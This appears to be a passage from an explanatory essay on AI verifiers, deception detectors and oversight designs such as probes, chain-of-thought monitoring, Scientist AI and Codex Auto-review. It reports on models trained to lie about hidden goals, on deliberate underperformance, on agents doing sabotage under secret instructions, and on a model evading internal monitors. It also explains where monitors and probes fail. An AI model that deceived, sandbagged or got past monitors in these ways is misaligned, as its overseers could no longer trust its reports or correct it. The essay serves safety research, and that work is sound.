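Suppose the verifier passes 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If the generator solves the problem 20% of the time, the accuracy is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the generator solves it 2% of the time, the accuracy is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or 16%. In the second case, a hundred samples have an 87% chance of including a right answer, but the operator still usually submits a wrong one. To reach 90% accuracy in that case with the same t, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 500.

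Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how imperfect verifiers limit the accuracy gained by resampling on programming problems. The verifiers were two benchmarks' unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Much larger sets of tests then showed which accepted programs worked. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Most of the effect came from problems whose original tests were poor.

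They also counted the harm done by wrong programs. If a right program scores 1 and a wrong one that passes scores −4, submitting an accepted program has a positive expected score only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so even the 69% above is too low. With these values, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. Later attempts were riskier because programs for the easy problems passed early, and on the remaining problems a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

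A later test confirms the ceiling and adds detail. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that after N independent samples the chance of submitting a right answer is

pt/s × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single sample passes.

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that at least one sample passes. In the example with p = 0.02, ten samples give 11% and a hundred give almost the full 16%. Iyengar also proves that wrong answers that pass lower the success rate by at most N × f. If f is 0.001, the loss with ten samples is at most one percentage point, so a verifier this strict is almost as good as a perfect one until the number of samples gets large.

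Iyengar found that the original tests for one benchmark passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier study by Stroebl and colleagues, which compared the share of *passing* programs that were wrong. That share can still be higher for the weak model. Suppose that all correct programs pass and that the two models solve 10% and 90% of problems. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests still catch a smaller share of the strong model's mistakes, as the language-model verifiers of Zhou and colleagues did.

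On a set of mathematics problems, 16 of 19 reward models passed a stronger generator's wrong answers more often than a weaker one's. That number fell to 9 when Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed. Adjusting thresholds can fix much of this problem for verifiers that give a score, but not for unit tests, which have no threshold.

An operator can also submit the highest-scoring answer instead of any answer that passes. Accuracy is then limited by how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct, and this limit can be higher or lower than before. On those mathematics problems, this method reached between 86% and 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for language models that voted on whether to accept each answer. On graduate-level science questions, it reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single yes-or-no judgement.

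Judging the same answer more times helps only if it changes the ratio of t to f. On the science questions, a majority of nine judgements passed fewer wrong answers and more right ones than a single judgement did, which improved success by up to 4.8 points. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, and extra votes made almost no difference.

A verifier can lower the success rate when there is only one answer to judge. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of software problems on its first attempt, but only 25.1% when a verifier could reject that attempt, because the verifier rejected some good fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

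### Unit tests and proof checkers

Tests and proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. Both check exactly what somebody specified, and nothing else.

Stroebl and colleagues examined wrong programs that had passed incomplete tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. Wrong programs that passed also followed naming and layout instructions less often than correct programs did, and the tests didn't check those instructions either. The gaps matter even more if developers use the same tests to train a generator, because it may learn to exploit them.

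A proof checker works on a theorem and proof that a mathematician or a model has written in a formal language. It confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. Wrong proofs of the stated theorem do not pass, so f is zero and the formula gives 100% for any solve rate above zero. A low t then only means the generator needs more samples, unless the checker can't accept any of the right proofs it writes.

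The formal theorem can still be the wrong one. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but the formal version omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The statement becomes trivial, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line proof. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and people can miss such mistakes.

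Simpler mechanical checks can also miss wrong answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts step verifiers, which predict whether a step is correct, with checks that each part of a program receives and returns the right type of data. These type checks need no labelled steps, and some cover every possible case. But they don't catch a function that returns the wrong price, because the wrong price is still the right type of data.

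### Training a verifier to judge code without running it

Good tests are scarce, and some code is difficult to run. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) therefore studied how to train verifiers that judge code by reading it, without running it. They collected solutions to 4,903 programming-contest problems and ran them to find out which passed all the tests. The verifier received two to five programs and had to pick the only one that was fully correct. In training, the wrong programs came from weak generators and passed at most half of the tests.

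The full method let the verifier reason at length, rewarded it for picking the right program, and trained it on verdicts it had just written, both right and wrong. The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of new problems for verifiers with different numbers of parameters. Guessing would score about 32%.

| Training method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
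|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning only | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Verdicts collected in advance | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Right verdicts only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Fresh verdicts mattered most for the smallest verifier. Before training, it picked the right program only about 1% of the time, so verdicts collected in advance had little in common with what it would write. The largest verifier benefited most from long reasoning. Part of that difference comes from the amount of text allowed, but with the same limit for both versions, the reasoning style still added 8 points for the largest verifier and only 2 for the smallest. Leaving out wrong verdicts lowered scores by 12 or 13 points at every size.

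The largest verifier scored 88% on programs like those in training, 84% on programs by stronger generators, and only 67% on wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of the tests. Nearly correct code therefore lowered its score more than stronger generators did. However, the test with stronger generators held the quality of the wrong programs constant, and in ordinary use a stronger generator's mistakes are probably closer to correct.

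One program in every set was correct, so these verifiers never had to reject a whole set, and a tendency to approve could not show up in their scores. If a generator solves a problem 2% of the time, five samples will all be wrong in about 90% of cases, and a verifier that always picks one will submit a wrong program in those cases.

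## Detectors of deception

A deception detector is meant to identify when a model states something it represents as false, so it has to compare the statement with the model's own information as well as with the facts. This is harder than verification, because a verifier only has to check whether an answer is right, which it can do with an answer key or a set of tests.

### One statement, four explanations

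Suppose a coding agent reports "All tests passed" when two of them failed. The report is a mistake if the agent misread the test log and represents the tests as passed. It is a guess if the agent never ran the tests and wrote the sentence because such reports usually end that way. In that case, the agent may not represent the sentence as either true or false. The report is role-play if a user asked for a scene in which a dishonest programmer reassures the boss. It is a lie if the agent registered the two failures and told the user otherwise.

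Rerunning the tests would show that the sentence is false in all four cases, but a deception detector should flag only the lie. It should even flag some true statements, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS*. For example, if every test had passed but an out-of-date log showed a failure, an agent that trusted the log and reported success would still be stating something it represents as false.

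Researchers usually call what a model represents as true its "beliefs". In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the word pragmatically. For example, a model believes that the tests failed to the extent that attributing this belief to it helps predict what it does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may contain the fact, as when the agent has just opened the log. The model may state the fact reliably once researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say something else. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. A careful reader can catch a lie that contradicts the conversation, but other lies leave no trace in the text. If two models use the same words to deny having a hidden goal, and only one has it, no critic can tell from the transcripts which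 one is lying.

Smith and colleagues are more concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give somebody a false belief to achieve something. This doesn't require a false statement, since an agent could write "I ran the full test suite" and leave out that some tests failed. A detector of false statements can still help if somebody then asks whether every test passed, because the agent has to admit the failures or lie.

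### Why reliable examples are scarce

To measure a detector's recall, researchers need examples they know are lies. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field doesn't have them.

Some deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. A dog that has learned to whine at the door to get into the garden to play makes its owner wrongly believe it needs to relieve itself, but the dog may have no idea what the owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is anticipating what the opponent will conclude. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that catches it might miss a planned deception.

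Chatbots rarely deceive people unprompted, so researchers often assign them a role. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and must tell the President whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. MASK would count the reply as dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it very often named AI researchers and engineers. It seldom named them for prompts from real applications.

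A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, though it readily abandoned its MASK characters when asked to stop role-playing. They suspect that Gemini's claim to be Qwen was closer to a sincere error than a lie.

Researchers can instead train a model to lie, but this doesn't solve the problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Showing that it does is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only be sure of lies that some method already detects. Lies that no method can detect are left out of the test sets, which probably makes detectors look better than they are.

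### Answers to follow-up questions

In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector that questions a model further after a suspected lie and needs no access to the model's activations. In the version that Cooney and colleagues describe, the detector asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, it records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a simple classifier uses the 50 numbers to judge whether the earlier answer was a lie. The training examples are science questions that the model can answer correctly, some answered under an instruction to be honest and others under an instruction to deceive. Pacchiardi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal, where guessing would give 0.5.

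Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this detector on newer models. When prompts pushed the models to lie in response to trivia questions they could answer correctly, the detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.81.

The researchers also tested the detector on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. One was trained to treat its user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. On 13 model organisms with various secrets, the detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.85 on lies that the original models were prompted to tell. It did just as badly when a model was instructed, rather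 than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The detector therefore seems to fail on this kind of denial whether it comes from training or from instructions.

Asking "Did you lie?" is simpler, and the reply can be informative even when it is a denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues compute a self-report score,

log P(reply that admits the lie) − log P(reply that denies it).

A model that answers "no" may still give "yes" an unusually high probability. The probability of "yes", used as a deception score, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight model organisms with hidden goals, slightly above the 0.908 of the researchers' most elaborate probe.

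Some models, however, confess to objectives or traits they don't have, which would mislead an auditor who took their answers at face value. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about its objectives, it gave four false confessions across 22 questions, including that it had a hidden objective. On questions about four specific hidden traits, it falsely confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

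### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it sometimes contains evidence of deception. The model organism above wrote that it did know the user was female and should deny it. A detector that reads this text may need no special training. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro each conversation without the instructions that had prompted the lie, and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 that the model had lied. They counted 8 or more as a flag. On prompted lies, GPT-5.5 Pro's balanced accuracy reached 0.99 for Kimi K2.5 but was only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

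This detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms, the best of the four methods in the study. But the researchers kept only lies for which the model's belief was visible in its chain of thought, so the test favoured a detector that reads the chain of thought.

Smith and colleagues note that today's models are much less capable when they can't reason in writing, and that the most sophisticated deceptions known so far relied on written reasoning. So a model that needs text to work out a complicated plan will probably leave evidence of it in its chain of thought. But the chain of thought doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer, and a lie that doesn't appear in it will look honest. If researchers also use the chain of thought to label their examples, they will count such lies as honest answers and won't know how many the detector missed.

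Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite cases in which developers unintentionally put training pressure on their models' reasoning, which could teach a model to leave things out of its chain of thought.

OpenAI tries to measure how useful the reasoning still is to monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. The tests measure what information a monitor needs to catch the model. If a hypothetical monitor catches 60% of misbehaviour from a model's actions alone and 90% when it also reads the reasoning, the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. OpenAI runs some tests under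 ordinary conditions and others with an incentive for the model to evade the monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, reports that monitorability has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease "substantial".

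Most of the findings on evasion come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can evade it, not of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, some of the difference could come from less informative reasoning rather than better behaviour.

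The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run the same layers several times before it writes the next word fragment, and so do more of its computation without text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would follow and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. OpenAI continues to monitor chains of thought, but it accepts that auditors will need other methods too.

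### Probes for deception

Probes don't need the model to write anything down. Like Anthropic's probe for harmful content, most deception probes compute a weighted sum of the model's activations, z = w·a + c. In the standard form, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use as a baseline in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the estimated probability of deception is

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until deceptive examples get high values and honest ones get low values. A simpler method takes the average activations for deceptive examples, subtracts the average for honest ones, and uses the result as w.

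Probes for deception are usually trained on contrasting pairs of examples. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such pairs in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the data. Each pair contains the same scientific fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns from the activations over the statement, except for its last few tokens. Because the statement is identical, the probe cannot use its topic or wording to tell the two examples apart. But the instructions differ, so the probe might learn to recognise an order to deceive instead of a deception.

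The detector averages the probe's scores over all the word fragments in an answer and compares the average with a threshold chosen to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at this false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual word fragments rather than the averages for whole answers. With a threshold based on whole answers, the share of lies caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, only about 7% of the answers flagged by the corrected detector would be lies.

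The tests also included cases that may not count as lies. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on an insider tip and then has to tell its boss whether it did. Smith and colleagues ask whether this is deception or a model playing the part of a dishonest trader.

### Different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a test set that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built in 2025, covers several kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers across seven datasets and four models. The original study found that existing detectors often did little better than chance. Moustafa and colleagues tested further probes on four of the datasets. The table shows AUROC on lies by Mistral Small 3.1 for a probe trained on other data and for one trained on half of the dataset it is tested on.

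| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Reversing the probe's scores would raise this to 0.87 but lower the first row to 0.16. The activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers in every dataset, but the pattern the probe learned from other data doesn't capture it. The last column may also overstate how well the probes work, because a probe trained on one dataset can use any incidental feature its lies share.

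Some of the labels are probably also wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the third dataset's examples from Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies. Many of the multiple-choice questions appeared to have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so a model that contradicted the key may have been telling the truth.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions in the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, but it still suggests that an operator who knows which kind of deception to expect should train a probe for it.

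### What probes may be detecting instead

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for cues that mislead probes. In one test, they asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then scored two prepared replies, "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more honest, and the exception was a probe whose scores were usually inverted. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.17. Most of the probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience. This might also explain the inverted score in the table, since a model that denies hazardous knowledge is doing roughly what its training encouraged.

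The researchers also had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was staged. Most probes distinguished these answers from an ordinary assistant's, but the two sets also came with different instructions. When the researchers placed the same instructions before both sets, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

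Unlike the bracket test, this second test depends on a debatable definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count the conspiracy theorist's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant says, and because a user receives the same false information either way. Under the definition that Smith and colleagues discuss, the answer may be role-play or even a sincere statement.

The training data for their own probe also included cases in which the instructions called for a wrong answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when both sets of answers followed the same instructions, and perfect scores on three tests for misleading cues. They acknowledge that the perfect scores are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove those cues. Other misleading cues probably remain.

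### Probes on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe on their model organisms. One followed the Goldowsky-Dill design. The other, Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations as it answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied. To train this probe, they asked models which country a famous city is in, under instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it.

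The Goldowsky-Dill design's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, and Did-You-Lie's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the old thresholds no longer separated the two kinds of answer. This resembles what Shire and Kim found when an update changed the guarded model. A new threshold might recover some of the loss if the auditor had honest answers from the same model to set it with.

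Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got much better results with more data and larger probes. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, and their largest probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many word fragments. After an agent's action, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another. The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies, which cancels out whatever the surrounding conversation adds to both.

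They applied this to agents with secret instructions to do something harmful alongside their normal task. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's steps after the sabotage began than the monitor Kimi K3 did. However, the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. Leading commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests. And these agents were following instructions, so the results don't show whether the probe would catch a deception that a model planned for itself.

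The same method worked on many hidden goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight model organisms, about 0.82 for the two that concealed a user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at mathematics. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues. The higher scores suggest that the earlier probes missed information in the activations, though both studies used the chain of thought to select the lies.

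The remaining model organism secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that setting, in which case the denial is not a lie, and an auditor who tested only the free service would miss the goal even with a perfect lie detector.

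False alarms may also limit the use of these probes, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can take hundreds of steps in one task, and the probe checks each step. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm.

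## Building a system around its critics

Whether a critic improves a working system depends on its recall and precision, when its verdicts arrive, and what the system does with them. The timing and the system's response matter most for an *agent*, a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands or opening web pages. A critic that interrupts an agent may stop a mistake, but it may also derail a task that was going well.

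### Before an action, during a task, after a draft

A critic can check each action before the agent takes it. *OSGuard* (2026) describes such a critic for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. Given the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, the critic labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The system carries out only allowed actions. When the critic blocks an action, it also briefly explains why, and the agent proposes another from the same state. The critic works like Minsky's suppressor, and its verdict combines a veto with a request for revision.

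Other critics watch a task as it proceeds and intervene when it seems to be failing. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested two ways of intervening. With rollback, the system undoes the agent's latest action, restores the earlier state and lets the agent try again. With append, the action stands and the system warns the agent that it will probably fail. Rollback works only for actions the system can reverse, such as editing a file, and not for actions like sending an email.

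A critic can also check an answer after it is complete. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had GPT-4o-mini solve a mathematics problem and then insisted on a particular wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. They then had six copies of the same model vote on each final answer. If too few approved, the system discarded the answer and generated a new one. (The paper gives the required number of approvals as four, but its predicted failure rate matches its formula's result for three.) Of 1,000 accepted answers, 15.6% were wrong, and each accepted answer cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. The test used a single problem, chosen because the model usually gave in.

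Finally, the system can hand the decision to a person. This is the slowest option, and it only works if somebody is available and still paying attention after many earlier requests.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the design. A system that discards a good draft only has to write another, but one that vetoes the only action that would have worked fails the task. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold for rejection when the system can try again.

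### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes organising whole projects around critics. His "open agency" model divides planning and action among separate components, whereas much writing about advanced AI describes a single agent that forms and carries out its own plans. Generative models write many different plans in response to a prompt. A varied set of independent critics evaluates the plans and helps select one. Other agents then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while further critics monitor the results and guide revisions.

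One of Drexler's examples is building a factory. A model might write twenty plans, and critics might check the cost, safety and legality of each. Managers could then choose a plan and give one agent a fixed budget to order the steel. No component both invents a plan and judges whether it is good enough. Drexler adds that other components have to be able to follow the plans, so people can often read them too, and that a poorly explained plan is a good one to reject. Rejecting a plan does little harm because the system discards most of them anyway.

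The main objection is that dividing the work may concentrate the danger in one component without reducing it. If every component is weak, the system can't do the hardest parts of a project. If one component is capable enough to devise a plan that nobody else could, it may be as dangerous as the single agent, and the critics may not recognise the harm in its plan.

Drexler replies that the model divides roles, not ability, so an arbitrarily capable system could fill any of them. A harmful plan would still have to get past critics that gain nothing by approving it. To defeat the arrangement, the planner and the critics would have to collude. Defenders of the model argue that such collusion is fragile under conditions that are easy to create, even among very capable systems.

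I think this approach guards against collusion better than it guards against error. A system that writes many plans and keeps the one with the highest rating will tend to select plans that its critics overrate. This happened without any collusion in long searches with Cobbe and colleagues' answer verifier. Critics that share the planner's blind spots would make the problem worse. Drexler's essay is an argument about design and reports no experiments. He also accepts that a single agent may be more efficient for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving.

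### A guardrail that estimates the chance of harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on one very trustworthy critic, called Scientist AI, instead of many varied ones. Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit.

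Such a critic should report what is likely to be true rather than what people tend to write. Its training data would therefore keep "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" separate from "the bridge is safe". The system observes the first statement directly but has to infer the probability of the second, using the engineer's report as one piece of evidence.

Choosing the limit is difficult even when the estimates are good. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a forerunner of the proposal, simulated agents that could die from a harmful action. A guardrail given the true probabilities prevented nearly all deaths when the limit was low enough, but with a limit of 10% the agents often died. Risks below the limit add up over many actions. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 5% chance of death, has a 64% chance of dying.

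A more recent version of the design, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. The system withholds the answer if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α,

where p₁ is the probability of harm if it answers, p₀ the probability if it doesn't, and α the limit. Suppose that harm has a probability of 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it. The difference is about 2.3, so the system withholds the answer if α is 2 and gives it if α is 3. This rule doesn't penalise an answer for dangers that exist anyway.

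One risk is that the critic becomes an agent itself, since its predictions influence the people who read them. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, the critic could score well by making the world easier to predict. Some predictions also fulfil themselves. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive may also come true. If both forecasts would be accurate, a critic free to choose between them could decide whether the bank fails.

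Bengio and colleagues reply that training would use a fixed dataset and would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The critic would also keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

The 2026 paper adds a mathematical bound. It considers critics that fit the training data about equally well and asks what share of them would be dangerous behind the guardrail. If R is the largest such share before training, and training can multiply it by at most C, then

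probability of a dangerous critic ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a million and C is 100, for example, the probability is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards those underestimates. Nobody has measured either number, so the bound is only as reliable as these arguments.

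LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, calls the framework "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI" in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper claims less than that, since it excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation, and leaves hostile questions and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an AI system reads) to future work. These are among the most common reasons existing critics miss problems. The paper also describes what the system must do but doesn't supply a finished method for preparing the training data. It mainly addresses whether the critic would work against its users, with much less on how many harmful actions the critic would catch.

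### Auto-review, a critic in everyday use

In April 2026, OpenAI added a reviewer for actions to Codex, which already had one for code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new reviewer. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands. Anything else, such as a request to a website, needs the user's approval.

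Constant requests for approval had made people less careful. Some users switched the restrictions off, and others wrote very broad exceptions, such as one that allowed every command beginning with "python". Many of the remaining approvals came from people who were tired or didn't understand the command.

With Auto-review, a separate agent judges each request to leave the sandbox. It considers the user's intent, the security policy, the surroundings and the likely effect, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. OpenAI keeps it separate because it trains the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval rules as obstacles. The reviewer only has to judge the request. Using a separate model call also makes it easier for developers to test and improve the reviewer's policy. The separation gives less protection against mistakes that both models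 tend to make.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. A denial comes with a reason, which helps the agent find an acceptable alternative. If the reviewer denies several requests, the system stops the run, partly to discourage the agent from trying to game the reviewer.

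The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were correct. In a separate measurement, Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review's decisions on OpenAI's internal traffic with users' own approvals, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests. If it denies 0.9% of acceptable requests, it would deny six or seven out of 720 even if none were dangerous. Some of the users' approvals were probably careless, so some denials may have been right. A false alarm does little damage here, since the agent usually continues by another route.

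Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so OpenAI used artificial ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions by an overeager agent that would have transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or done something irreversible. On artificial prompt injections aimed at the most serious kinds of harm, it denied 99.3%. When OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%, though the company says Auto-review let those cases through mostly because they weren't serious enough. Real dangerous actions could be easier or harder to recognise than the artificial ones.

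OpenAI's testers also found that the reviewer could be misled, and the company says that people shouldn't treat it as a guarantee of security. OpenAI doesn't claim that Auto-review protects against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in the snapshot took place without review. OpenAI recommends other methods for that risk, including monitoring the model's chain of thought.

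### How an accurate critic can lower success

Auto-review interrupts few tasks. A critic that intervenes more often can do more harm than good, even if it is usually right. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent completes without a critic. The critic flags a share r of the tasks that would fail (its recall), and its intervention rescues a share c of those. It also flags a share f of the tasks that would succeed (its false-alarm rate), and the interruption ruins a share d of those. The change in the success rate is

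(1 − s)rc − sfd.

Suppose that r is 0.9, c is 0.3, f is 0.15 and d is 0.6. The effect depends on how good the agent already is:

| | Agent succeeds 80% of the time | Agent succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tasks rescued | 5.4 points | 16.2 points |
| Successful tasks ruined | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Change in success rate | −1.8 points | +12.6 points |

The same critic hurts the better agent because that agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to ruin. It breaks even when

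s = rc/(rc + fd),

which is 75% in this example. Perfect recall would not save it at a success rate of 80%, where the change would still be −1.2 points. Halving the false-alarm rate would turn the loss into a gain of 1.8 points. So a team that improves its agent may have to retrain or remove a critic that used to help.

### An agent study with a strong critic

Vasudev and colleagues found losses much larger than those in the example. They trained a small critic to predict, at each step, whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, so it nearly always scored steps from failing runs higher than steps from successful ones. They then let it intervene up to three times per task, by rollback or warning.

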